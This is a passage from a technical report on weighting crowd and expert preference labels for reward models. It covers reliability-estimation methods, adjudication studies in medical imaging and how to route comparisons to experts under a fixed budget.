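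Shejole and colleagues compared eight methods on two sets of human judgements. In the face-age data, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. In the passage data, which Chen and colleagues originally collected, 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that the final scores put in the correct order:

| Method | Face-age accuracy | Face-age running time | Passage accuracy |
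|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry without reliability | 79.01% | 0.9 seconds | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 seconds | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 83 seconds | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 6.6 seconds | 69.59% |

Estimating reliability barely helped on the face-age data. The dataset's creators had already removed people who failed gold items with large age gaps, which left few careless annotators. Each face also appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, enough for many scattered errors to cancel out. BoRaEM uses the same formula for choices as HBTL, and its main advantage was running about thirteen times as fast.

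Crowd-BT did best on the smaller passage data, where it gained two points over the ordinary model. So neither formula is better for every crowd, and a developer with some gold items can try both.

Estimating reliability mattered more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face-age data, until they made up 44.4% of all annotators. Some spammers chose at random, some always favoured the same side of the screen, and some reversed the correct answer. BoRaEM, HBTL and a close relative held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's performance dropped substantially.

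These spammers were comparatively easy to detect because random clicks and a preference for the left side have nothing to do with which face is older, and the people who reversed their answers were always outnumbered. The experiment is good evidence that the methods can cope with careless or hostile workers, but it doesn't test a crowd in which most people make the same plausible mistake.

The theoretical guarantee is also narrow. Shejole and colleagues prove that each step of BoRaEM comes close to its best solution when all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Two items can then differ by at most 0.2, so even an annotator they define as perfect would choose the better one at most 55% of the time. The scores in their experiments were much more spread out.

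### Finding reliable people from patterns of agreement

Chhan and colleagues took the weights for their simulated crowds from the spectral meta-learner, an older method that needs no rounds of guessing. It records a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then calculates the covariance between each pair of annotators, which measures how much their choices move together. If errors are independent and A and B are equally often correct, the covariance between two people with accuracies p₁ and p₂ is:

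(2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

If a pharmacist is right 90% of the time and a crowdworker is right 70% of the time, their labels have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The labels of two such crowdworkers have a covariance of only 0.16. The pharmacist stands out by agreeing with each crowdworker more than the crowdworkers agree with one another.

The method then finds the leading eigenvector of the table of covariances, which is a list of one number per person. Once scaled, the products of pairs of these numbers come as close as possible to reproducing the whole table. In a large crowd, the numbers for the pharmacist and a crowdworker would be roughly in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so the pharmacist's vote would count about twice as much. Under the log-odds rule, it would count 2.6 times as much.

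The calculation takes a few lines of code and has no settings to tune, but every annotator must label every comparison, which is feasible in a pilot but rarely in a full preference dataset. The method also requires most annotators to share the same aim, because an eigenvector, like the Boltzmann model, fits equally well with all its signs reversed.

The same numbers can separate groups with different aims, such as the people who wanted the simulated robot to run and those who wanted it to jump. When Chhan and colleagues enlarged that crowd to 150, a standard statistical test on the weights from early in training correctly found two groups. Later in training, once the robot could do both at once, the groups gave similar labels and the test found only one group. A developer looking for differences between pools therefore needs comparisons on which the pools would disagree.

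### When the expert is scored as unreliable

Like the log-odds rule, the methods so far assume that annotators make errors independently. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for ranking AI systems that also uses confusion matrices, lists this assumption among its limitations. When errors in a mixed pool are correlated, the result can be the opposite of what the developer wants.

Suppose a pharmacist and three crowdworkers label 100 comparisons. The pharmacist labels them all correctly. A confident tone misleads all three crowdworkers on the same 30 comparisons, and they label the other 70 correctly. If Dawid-Skene starts from the majority vote, it treats the crowdworkers' answers as the truth and scores each crowdworker as 100% accurate and the pharmacist as 70% accurate. Later rounds leave these scores unchanged.

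A better starting point would not solve the problem, because the wrong explanation has a much higher likelihood. If the crowdworkers are always right, one person has made 30 errors, whereas if the pharmacist is always right, three people have each made errors on the same 30 comparisons, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if their errors were independent, as the model assumes. Under the model, the labels are about 10^53 times more likely if the crowdworkers are right. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the model more confident in the wrong explanation.

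In this extreme case, the larger group wins whether or not it is right. Two pharmacists who always agreed would still lose to the three crowdworkers. With two people in each group, as in MultiPref, the two explanations would be equally likely, and the result would depend on the starting point.

The same thing happens when someone measures people directly against an imperfect reference. Torrance (1994) gives the example of junior clinicians judged against a senior clinician who is sometimes wrong, which generally makes the juniors' error rates look too high. Here the crowd is the reference, so the expert looks less accurate than they are.

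The other models have the same problem. A spectral method would give the pharmacist about half the weight of each crowdworker. In Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann model, the crowd's labels largely determine the scores used to judge the pharmacist. Modelling difficulty could make the problem worse. When three out of four people agree, GLAD tends to treat the item as fairly easy, and errors on easy items count heavily against an annotator. GLAD also can't represent an item that most annotators with positive ability get wrong, because even the hardest item only reduces their accuracy to chance.

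An unexpectedly low score for an expert is a warning sign. If the comparisons on which the expert and the crowd disagree are mostly in the expert's own field, the crowd may be sharing an error, and the developer can ask a second expert to label those comparisons.

### Using outside information

The original labels alone can't show whether the expert or the crowd is right, so the developer has to add information from another source. If the three crowdworkers act as one voter, there are only two independent observers, which is too few to estimate anyone's error rates.

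Gold items, whose correct answers are known, are the most direct source of evidence about reliability. Whitehill and colleagues suggest holding the true labels of these items fixed so that EM can't change them. But a small number of gold items can have little effect on the estimates. Suppose the four annotators label 1,000 comparisons in the same pattern as before, and 50 typical ones are gold items. The crowdworkers get 15 of the 50 wrong, but the model still treats their answers as correct on the other 950. It therefore estimates their accuracy at 98.5%, against 71.5% for the pharmacist.

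Using the gold items only to choose the starting point doesn't work here either. Suppose the developer starts the 100-comparison example with accuracies from 50 separate gold items, 70% for each crowdworker and 98% for the pharmacist. In the first round, the estimated chance that the pharmacist is right on each disputed comparison is 80%. It falls to 33% in the second round and below 1% in the third, because the crowdworkers' agreement raises their estimated accuracy each round.

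The safer method is to estimate reliability from the gold items alone and keep those estimates fixed in later rounds. The pharmacist's log-odds weight is then 3.9, enough to outvote the three crowdworkers, whose weights total 2.5. This works only if the gold answers come from outside the crowd. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer without experts could use as gold items the pairs on which more than ten annotators voted and at least 90% agreed. That would detect spammers, but it would also turn the crowd's most widely shared mistakes into gold answers.

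A developer can also start with a prior that favours the experts, which in effect adds imaginary correct labels to their records. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, used this method alongside gold items. It gave its in-house experts a strong prior worth 50 counts because they had no record with the crowd.

Even a prior of this size may not be enough when the crowd's members make the same errors. Adding 50 imaginary correct labels to the pharmacist's 100 real ones raises the estimated accuracy from 70% to 80%. With 1,000 real labels in the same pattern, those 50 labels raise it only to 71%. The prior therefore has to grow with the dataset to keep its influence. The developer should also base it on evidence such as a test or a gold-item record, since otherwise the estimate will just reflect the developer's confidence in the expert.

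The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, suggests a weaker prior. With two possible labels, it assumes an average accuracy of 83% but carries only as much weight as six labels for each possible true answer. That keeps estimates sensible for people who have labelled little, but it can't stop a large crowd from outweighing an expert.

If the developer knows what misleads annotators, the model can account for it. FactorBT, one of the methods that Shejole and colleagues tested, assumes that annotators sometimes choose according to irrelevant features such as a response's position on the screen. The developer could add length or a confident tone to these features. But length is not always irrelevant, and the model can correct only for features that someone has thought to include.

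*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, jointly estimates the probability that the current label is correct and the probability that the annotators share a lasting bias. It updates both as new judgements arrive. This is better than treating three matching votes as three separate pieces of evidence, since the annotators may agree because of a shared bias. The next judgement still has to come from someone who is unlikely to share that bias.

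Estimating each annotator's accuracy separately for each subject can also help, but these estimates can correct a shared error only if they come from gold items. Otherwise, the crowd's answers would be treated as the truth within each subject.

Each extra parameter requires more labels to estimate. The Boltzmann model has one reliability parameter per person, while a confusion matrix has two free parameters per person for two labels and six if ties are allowed. Shejole and colleagues found that in simulations with sparse data and no hostile annotators, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model beat the methods that estimate reliability. One such simulation had 500 people and 2,000 comparisons, or four per person. Estimating reliability did help in the passage data, where people judged about 19 comparisons each.

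Chen and colleagues capped each person at 40 judgements in that project so that a few prolific annotators could not dominate it. A developer who wants to measure individual reliability has a reason to allow more judgements per person. Where that isn't possible, one estimate for the whole pool will be more stable than hundreds of individual ones, provided its members are about equally skilled.

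## Settling disagreements in medical annotation

Weighting votes by reliability can settle a disagreement without revealing its cause. In adjudication, experts look at the disputed item again. Medical researchers need trustworthy diagnoses to test software that reads scans, so they have compared discussion with voting on the same images.

### What discussion found in eye photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the most advanced stage. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retinal specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until all three agreed. Krause and colleagues treated the agreed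 grade as correct.

By that standard, the individual specialists found 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of the moderate or worse cases. Taking their majority vote raised this to 88.1%. The specialists identified the remaining 11.9%, or 25 of 210 photographs, only through discussion. Each specialist wrongly flagged less than 1% of the healthier eyes.

The majority did about as well as the formula for independent votes predicts, which is that at least two of the three specialists would find 86.7% of cases. It still failed whenever two specialists overlooked the same faint sign. Since the panel discussed only photographs with differing grades, at least one specialist must have dissented on each of the 25, and a rule that drops outlying labels would have discarded those dissents. The majority had seen no disease at all on 22 of the 25 photographs.

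The same procedure can't reveal a mistake that all three specialists made, because they never discussed the photographs on which they agreed. The standard also favours the specialists, since it comes from their discussion. Even so, three general ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion each found 75% to 76% of the cases, about as many as two of the three specialists.

Some of the disagreements came from dust or marks on the camera lens. These can look like microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. The same mark appears in many photographs, so a grader who misreads it will repeat the error. In other cases, the specialists disagreed about whether a red spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, a distinction that can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate.

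A specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs where the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the agreed grade. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of these differences, lens marks and similar artefacts for 20%, and confusion between microaneurysms and bleeds for 16%.

Discussion also exposed differences in the specialists' definitions. The official scale was unclear about whether an eye with many bleeds was moderate or severe, and many disputes disappeared once the three agreed on more precise boundaries. In a related task, judging swelling at the centre of the retina, some specialists had counted fatty deposits within twice the distance the protocol allowed. Because they disagreed about the rule rather than what the photographs showed, one sentence in the guidelines could have prevented the dispute.

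### Adjudication protocols

Getting three specialists into one conversation is expensive, so other projects have used lighter procedures. Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested an algorithm on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. They used this protocol to set the correct grades:

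1. Two retinal specialists grade the photograph independently.
2. If they disagree, they take turns revising their grades. Each can see the other's grade and any comments.
3. If they still disagree after grading it three times each, a senior specialist decides independently.

Before they began, the specialists who graded severity held a teleconference and graded a small set together. Without such preparation, specialists can disagree about severity. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish retinal specialists with no special training in grading assessed 670 eyes. All three had agreed on the severity for only two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild.

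The Thai project also saved time by limiting which photographs the specialists reviewed. They adjudicated a photograph if the algorithm and the local grader disagreed and at least one of them had reported moderate or worse disease. They also checked a random sample of 1,250 photographs on which the two agreed. For the rest, the project treated the agreed grade as correct, so any mistake that the algorithm and the grader shared stayed in the reference grades unless the sample included it.

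The 13 local graders found 74% of moderate or worse cases overall, but individual rates ranged from 41% to 95%. Ophthalmologists had both the lowest and the highest rates, although the graders also included nurses and a technician. The later version of the paper, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, reports that every grader had at least two years' experience. Each person graded photographs from a different region, so some of the range may reflect harder cases. Even so, the range is a reason to test prospective adjudicators, whatever their credentials.

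Experts can settle disagreements without meeting in person. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, compared face-to-face discussion with an online system that specialists could use at different times. Grades from four online panels agreed closely with the face-to-face grades (kappas from 0.92 to 0.96). Panels that used a rubric based on individual features of the disease needed fewer rounds to reach agreement. With a similar rubric for written answers, annotators might assess factual errors, missing warnings and clarity before choosing the better response.

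### Accuracy or conformity

When annotators discuss a case until they agree, their agreement doesn't show that they are right. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested for this problem by giving 1,100 chest X-rays to two panels that had no contact with each other. Three radiologists from each panel read every X-ray alone, then discussed their disagreements in anonymous written comments. If discussion brings out evidence in the image, it should make the two panels' conclusions more alike, whereas if it only makes people conform, agreement should rise only within each panel.

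The table shows agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance:

| Finding | Two individual radiologists | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
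| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion helped most with fractures and fluid. When one radiologist pointed out a subtle fracture, the others generally accepted it. The panels could have skipped discussing fractures, because recording one whenever any of the three radiologists saw it produced an agreement of 0.75. The same shortcut produced an agreement of only 0.28 for fluid, because radiologists disagreed about how much fluid was enough to count.

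In one dispute about an enlarged heart, a lone dissenter measured the heart's width against the chest and convinced the other two. But discussion did not improve agreement about collapsed lungs, and the panels reached opposite conclusions about one such case. Agreement about nodules fell, partly because one panel was more likely to give an uncertain answer, which the analysis counted as a nodule.

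Two panels can also agree on a wrong answer, and the researchers had no CT scans to check against, so greater agreement between panels is only indirect evidence of accuracy. It is still much better evidence than agreement within one panel.

Choices between two options may be especially prone to conformity. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that when people exchange opinions before a vote, the initial majority tends to grow whether it is right or wrong. People who learn that they are in the majority have little reason to switch, so most of the switching is by the minority. In their model, the initial majority is favoured as long as:

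Π / (1 − Π) > R

Here Π is the majority's share of the group, and R is the average influence of a minority member divided by that of a majority member. In the warfarin example, the crowdworkers outnumber the pharmacist three to one, so the left side is 0.75/0.25, or 3. If the four saw only one another's votes, opinion would tend to move towards the pharmacist only when the pharmacist had more than three times the average crowdworker's influence.

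Sharing numerical estimates does not necessarily help. Becker and colleagues give the example of a committee deciding whether to build software or buy it for $100,000, when building would cost less. After discussion, the average estimate of the building cost falls from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth. Yet the share of members who think building costs more than buying rises from 60% to 80%, because two people's estimates move just above $100,000. Annotators who exchange strength ratings could have the same problem.

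When discussion enlarges a majority, the winning response stays the same but appears more certain. If a 2–1 vote becomes 3–0, a reward model trained on vote shares would learn a probability of 100% instead of 67%. The developer should therefore store the labels annotators gave before the discussion and use those to measure disagreement.

The eye specialists often moved towards a dissenter's view instead. This was probably because the dissenter could point out something in the photograph that the others could then see for themselves, whereas a vote alone gives the majority nothing new to examine.

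### Making a few adjudicated labels go further

Krause and colleagues found it impractical to adjudicate a full training set, so they trained their network on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, some from ophthalmologists and many from the graders of a screening service. They used 3,737 adjudicated photographs, equal to about 0.2% of the training set, to choose settings such as image resolution and network design.

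The improved network was better than an earlier one at detecting moderate or worse disease, judged against the specialists' agreed grades. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random diseased eye above a random healthier one, was 0.986, up from 0.942. But the new network also had more training photographs, a newer design and much sharper images, and sharper images alone raised the earlier network's AUC to 0.960. Krause and colleagues did not tune an otherwise identical network on majority grades, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from adjudication.

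Adjudicated grades sometimes made improvements easier to see. For mild or worse disease, sharper images seemed to help only slightly when the team measured performance against majority grades, but against adjudicated grades, AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A team with only majority grades might have abandoned a useful change. For moderate or worse disease, however, the gain from sharper images alone looked a little larger with majority grades.

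The team also trained the network to predict the screening service's grades and the ophthalmologists' grades separately instead of merging them. This let the two sources apply somewhat different standards without giving the network contradictory targets.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, extended this idea to individual doctors. They trained a shared network with 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the other doctors. For each photograph, training corrected only the outputs of doctors who had graded it. For a new photograph, the researchers averaged all 31 predictions.

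They then learned a weight for each output. For each training photograph, they combined the predictions for doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the grades it had received. An output could gain weight by being accurate or by making different errors from the others.

They tested each method on photographs that three retinal specialists had adjudicated:

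| Training method | Wrong grades |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Labels from an EM estimate of each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| Separate outputs, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Separate outputs, learned weights | 20.58% |

Estimating each doctor's reliability first and then training on the combined labels barely helped. Keeping the doctors' labels separate until after training helped much more, probably because the network could learn each doctor's habits. However, each doctor's weight came from agreement with other doctors, so the weighting would not correct an error they shared.

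Guan and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits after randomly changing 80% of the labels to wrong ones, and it still misclassified only 8.23% of new digits. The wrong labels were spread over nine digits, so the correct one remained the most common. Preference labels choose between only two responses, however, so every error favours the worse one. If 80% of labels were wrong, a reward model would learn to score the worse response higher.

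A reward model could have one output that predicts pharmacists' preferences and another that predicts crowdworkers' preferences. The model could learn general features of good answers from the crowd's many labels, and the developer could use the pharmacist output to score medical answers. If the pharmacists had labelled enough comparisons to train that output, a crowd preference for a confident tone would mainly affect the crowd output.

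*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) predicts each annotator's labels separately for subjective judgements of text, such as whether a message is hate speech. The people with the most relevant experience may be scarce on crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote would usually go against them. Separate predictions preserve their view without requiring anyone to decide that the others were wrong.

### Crowds that match individual experts

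Other medical projects have tested whether a filtered crowd could replace the experts. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a phone app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs, and classified each clip as having none, separate ones or merged ones. The app gave users feedback on practice clips and counted their opinions only while they were getting at least 80% of recent practice clips right.

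The crowd's combined label matched the majority of six experts on 87.9% of 198 test clips, compared with 85.0% for the average individual expert. Chance could easily explain that difference (P = .15). But each expert's own vote counted toward that majority. When the researchers compared each expert with the other five, the average expert scored 80.8% and the crowd 87.4%, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

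The overall figures conceal a weakness:

| Experts' majority label | Clips | Crowd agreed | Average expert agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Answering "none" for every clip would have scored 70%. The crowd did best on these common, normal clips and missed half of those with separate B-lines, although the gap between crowd and experts on that small group could be due to chance. Seven filtered opinions per clip did almost as well as the full set, which averaged about 41. Collecting fewer opinions would cut costs, but the similar results also suggest that annotators shared the remaining errors.

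Of the 114 crowd members whose opinions passed the filter, 53% reported medical experience, and they supplied 65% of the opinions that counted. Two of the researchers worked for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The study supports testing annotators and training them with feedback more than it supports hiring anyone who is available.

The savings may also be smaller than they look. The experts labelled about four clips a minute, so one expert could have labelled all 2,384 in roughly ten hours. At the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues paid their annotators, that would cost about $2,500. The crowd's prizes came to $1,100, not counting the cost of running the app.

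*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) used the same app for magnified photographs of skin. The researchers began with 31 features that dermatologists look for, but experts agreed so poorly that the researchers merged the features into nine groups and dropped three of the groups. For the remaining six, the median kappa between individual crowd members and a combined expert label ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 83% on test images. Half of the users who gave their occupation were physicians or medical students, and the researchers again included Centaur Labs employees.

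Merging categories makes a task easier, but the labels then contain less information. Crowd members can also agree with one another more than they agree with experts. For blood vessels, agreement was 0.80 among crowd members and 0.79 among experts, but only 0.73 between the two groups. The app's tutorial had left out several kinds of vessel, so the crowd may have learned a consistent but incomplete definition.

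In both of these projects, the correct answer was whatever experts said. Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) had a firmer standard in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, because laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every malignant diagnosis. Choosing among seven diagnoses, individual nonexperts were right 58.6% of the time and individual experts 68.4%. Groups of eight nonexperts were right 68.5% of the time.

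"Nonexpert" here meant anyone with ten years' experience of the technique or less, and 44% of the people who registered were certified dermatologists. The groups made different mistakes from the experts. They correctly identified slightly more of the malignant lesions, 76.9% against 74.0%, but fewer of the harmless ones, 80.1% against 85.8%. Even if the two sets of labels were equally accurate, they would not be interchangeable if one kind of mistake did more harm than the other.

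All these results compare a group with one expert. Several experts voting together would probably also beat one expert, as they did with the eye photographs. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore compare the crowd with as many experts as the same money would buy.

### From images to written answers

Whether a spot in an image is a lesion or a lens mark doesn't depend on how many people think it's a lesion, and laboratory tests can often settle a diagnosis. Evidence can also settle some disputes about written answers. A pharmacist who chose response A can show the crowdworkers a published warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, much as a radiologist can point to a fracture. Adjudication suits these cases because the annotators can check the evidence themselves instead of deferring to the person who found it.

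When annotators disagree over taste or priorities, as the psychiatrists did over mental-health answers, there may be nothing comparable to settle the disagreement. If they disagree about whether a poem is moving, the developer can just record how the votes split.

Many disputes fall between these extremes because the instructions are vague. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) distinguishes unclear tasks from real disagreement and treats them differently. Clearer rubrics can remove confusion about the task, and crowdworkers can help write them by suggesting rules for the items they disagree on most. Annotators can then deliberate over the disagreement that remains, though whether this works depends on the participants and the task.

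A developer can find out which kind of dispute a project has by copying the two-panel X-ray study. Two panels of experts first label the same few hundred comparisons independently. Each panel then discusses its disagreements anonymously, and anyone trying to change another person's mind has to give a reason or a source. If the panels' final labels agree no more often than their majority votes did before discussion, the discussions are probably making the experts more confident but not more accurate.

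Where correct answers exist, the developer can test the effect of discussion more directly by comparing the panel's accuracy before and after it on gold items that no member has seen. The developer can also ask each member privately to label the same items again a few weeks later. A pharmacist who learned about a drug interaction should keep the revised label, while someone who merely gave in may return to the original.

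## Choosing which comparisons go to experts

Few projects can pay experts to label every comparison, let alone to meet and discuss their disagreements. A developer therefore has to decide which comparisons are worth an expert's time. It helps to treat this as allocating a fixed budget.

### Spending a fixed budget

In this invented example, a developer has 10,000 comparisons with one crowd label each, and enough money for 500 expert labels. Every comparison has a correct answer. Crowdworkers are right on 90% of the easy comparisons, which make up 80% of the data, and on 55% of the hard ones. Experts are right on 95% of the easy comparisons and 90% of the hard ones. The crowd has therefore labelled 8,300 comparisons correctly and 1,700 wrongly.

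Replacing a crowd label with an expert label raises the chance of a correct label by 5 percentage points on an easy comparison and by 35 points on a hard one. If h is the share of the expert labels that go to hard comparisons, the expected number of extra correct labels is:

Gain = 500 × (0.05 + 0.30h)

| How the developer chooses the 500 | Share that are hard | Extra correct labels |
|---|---|---|
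| At random | 20% | 55 |
| With a detector that is right half the time | 50% | 100 |
| Knowing exactly which comparisons are hard | 100% | 175 |

Even a detector whose choices are hard only half the time nearly doubles the value of the budget.

The developer should also consider buying more crowd labels instead of expert labels. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three crowdworkers is right on 97.2% of the easy comparisons but only 57.5% of the hard ones. If an expert label costs ten times as much as a crowd label, the money for 500 expert labels buys 5,000 crowd labels. These could add two votes to each of 2,500 randomly chosen comparisons, which would yield about 156 more correct labels. Having experts label random comparisons yields more correct labels for the same money only if an expert label costs less than about 3.5 times as much as a crowd label.

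Collecting more votes doesn't help when crowdworkers all make the same mistakes. Experts are most useful for correcting these shared errors, which are also the hardest to find.

### Subject and disagreement

The cheapest way to route comparisons is by subject, as Nvidia did when it sent science and code to separate pools of annotators. A classifier can sort the prompts before anyone labels them. But many medical questions are easy, and a classifier might classify the warfarin question as one about back pain. Routing by subject will help little if crowdworkers are about equally accurate on gold items across subjects.

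Another option is to send experts the comparisons on which crowdworkers disagree. Suppose the developer buys a second crowd label for all 10,000 comparisons. If errors are independent, the two labels differ on 2,430. One crowdworker must be wrong on each of these, so sending 500 of them to experts gains about 215 correct labels. Sending 500 comparisons known to be hard would gain fewer, because a crowdworker is still right on 55% of those. But the second labels would cost as much as 1,000 expert labels, so disagreement is a cheap signal only if the project already collects several crowd labels per comparison.

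Sending experts only the comparisons on which crowdworkers disagree also misses every comparison on which they agree on the wrong answer. In this example, both crowdworkers are wrong on 485 comparisons, 405 of them hard. If they shared all their errors on hard comparisons, they would never disagree on one. The experts would then see only easy comparisons, most of which a third crowdworker could have settled, and 900 wrong labels on hard comparisons would go unnoticed. The three crowdworkers who all preferred the dangerous answer about warfarin would not trigger a review.

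Such cases may be fairly common, judging by how often unanimous experts and unanimous crowdworkers chose opposite winners in MultiPref. Selecting comparisons between closely matched models would not help find them either, because Jha found that the pools disagreed about equally often regardless of how close the models were in quality.

### Predicting difficulty

A developer can instead train a model to predict which items crowdworkers will get wrong. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) tested this with real crowdworkers and medical experts. The annotators marked phrases describing the participants, treatments and outcomes in summaries of clinical trials, rather than comparing answers.

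Yang and colleagues defined a sentence as difficult if the crowd's marks differed from the experts'. Experts had marked only the 191 test summaries, so for the 4,741 training summaries the researchers compared the crowd's marks with a model's predictions. They then trained a second model to estimate difficulty from the sentence alone. Its estimates correlated with the difficulty scores at 0.55 to 0.62. Agreement among crowdworkers correlated with them much more weakly, at 0.30 to 0.34.

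The researchers then paid five medical experts $3,000 to mark treatments again in the 1,000 summaries predicted to be hardest and in 1,000 chosen at random. About 250 summaries were in both groups. The table shows how well models trained on different labels matched the experts on the test summaries. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the text marked by the model that is correct with the share of the correct text that the model finds.

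| Training summaries | Labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hardest | Crowd | 58.45 |
| 1,000 hardest | Expert | 66.72 |
| 1,000 random | Crowd | 60.52 |
| 1,000 random | Expert | 67.04 |
| All | Crowd | 65.25 |
| All | Expert on 1,000 random, crowd on the rest | 68.34 |
| All | Expert on 1,000 hardest, crowd on the rest | 70.33 |

Expert labels on the hardest summaries raised the score by 8.3 points, compared with 6.5 for expert labels on random ones. When the model also had crowd labels for all the other summaries, the gains were 5.1 points for the hardest and 3.1 for random ones. With expert labels on only the 600 hardest summaries, the model scored 68.1, almost as high as with expert labels on 1,000 random ones.

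Part of this benefit was available without extra expert labels. When Yang and colleagues kept the crowd labels but gave difficult sentences less weight in training, the score rose from 65.25 to 68.76, slightly more than when experts labelled randomly chosen summaries. They also report no margins of error for the routing results. The result may not carry over to preference labels, because the crowdworkers mainly erred by overlooking relevant phrases, whereas someone comparing two answers has to choose one or call a tie. The study is still some of the best evidence for routing because the experts and crowdworkers were real people.

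### Uncertainty and stakes

A reward model can also flag comparisons for experts when it gives each response close to a 50% chance of winning. Some of these will be close calls on which experts would disagree too. And if the model has learned the crowd's preference for a confident tone, it will assign a high chance of winning to a confidently worded wrong answer about warfarin and won't flag that comparison.

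Most research on this signal is about which comparisons to label at all, rather than which to send to experts, and recent results are discouraging. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using AI judges in place of human annotators. Choosing comparisons by uncertainty gave almost no improvement in win rate over choosing at random, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Choosing by uncertainty did prevent some runs with the weakest model from losing much of their general ability. They tested only one such method, which picked prompts where the model was uncertain but then picked pairs of responses with a large difference in reward.

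Tests with human labels have not clearly shown that active selection helps. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, a 2026 study of simulated control tasks, no method of active selection beat its random counterpart on labels from real crowdworkers. The study suggests that the crowdworkers' labels may have reflected several preferences. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used existing labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and found that uncertainty sampling lagged at first and caught up later. A developer with only a few hundred expert labels might run out before uncertainty sampling catches up.

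Stakes matter as well as uncertainty. The value of an expert label is roughly the improvement in accuracy multiplied by the harm a wrong label would do. Suppose a mistake about medicine does ten times as much harm as a mistake about film trivia. If an expert improves accuracy by 0.05 on an easy medical comparison and by 0.35 on a hard trivia comparison, the medical label is worth 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, and the trivia label is worth 0.35. The expert should see the medical comparison, even though the crowd is usually right about it.

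A study of social-work records supports choosing labels by their effect on the final result. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) used expert labels on case notes to estimate how well different decision policies would work. It chose the notes that mattered most to that estimate, and needed 25% to 31% fewer expert labels than random selection for the same precision. The paper attributes the reduction to choosing notes for their effect on the final estimate, not for uncertainty alone.

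### Keeping a random sample

If experts see only flagged comparisons, the developer learns nothing about the rest, including whether the flags work. Some expert labels should therefore go to randomly chosen comparisons. In the budget example, reserving 100 of the 500 labels for a random sample would reduce the gain from 175 to 151 with perfect routing, and from 100 to 91 with the mediocre detector. If a shared error affects 2% of all comparisons, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected comparison.

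Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, show how to turn such a sample into a guarantee about labeling mistakes. Each cheap label, from a crowdworker or an AI model, comes with an uncertainty score. Experts label the comparisons that score above some threshold, and the developer accepts the cheap labels for the rest. The random sample shows how many mistakes the developer would accept at each threshold.

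Suppose the developer wants at most 5% of the final labels to be wrong and accepts a 5% risk of missing that target. With a random sample of 500 comparisons, the developer can raise the threshold until 18 wrong cheap labels fall below it. That is only 3.6% of the sample, but the upper confidence limit for the error rate is almost exactly 5%.

The guarantee holds even if some cheap labels are confidently wrong, because the random sample includes confident labels too. But expert labeling can become very expensive, because the developer has to lower the threshold to keep the confident mistakes out, which also sends experts many uncertain labels that were correct. Candès and colleagues suggest using a small expert sample to correct the uncertainty scores separately for each group of items, such as each subject.

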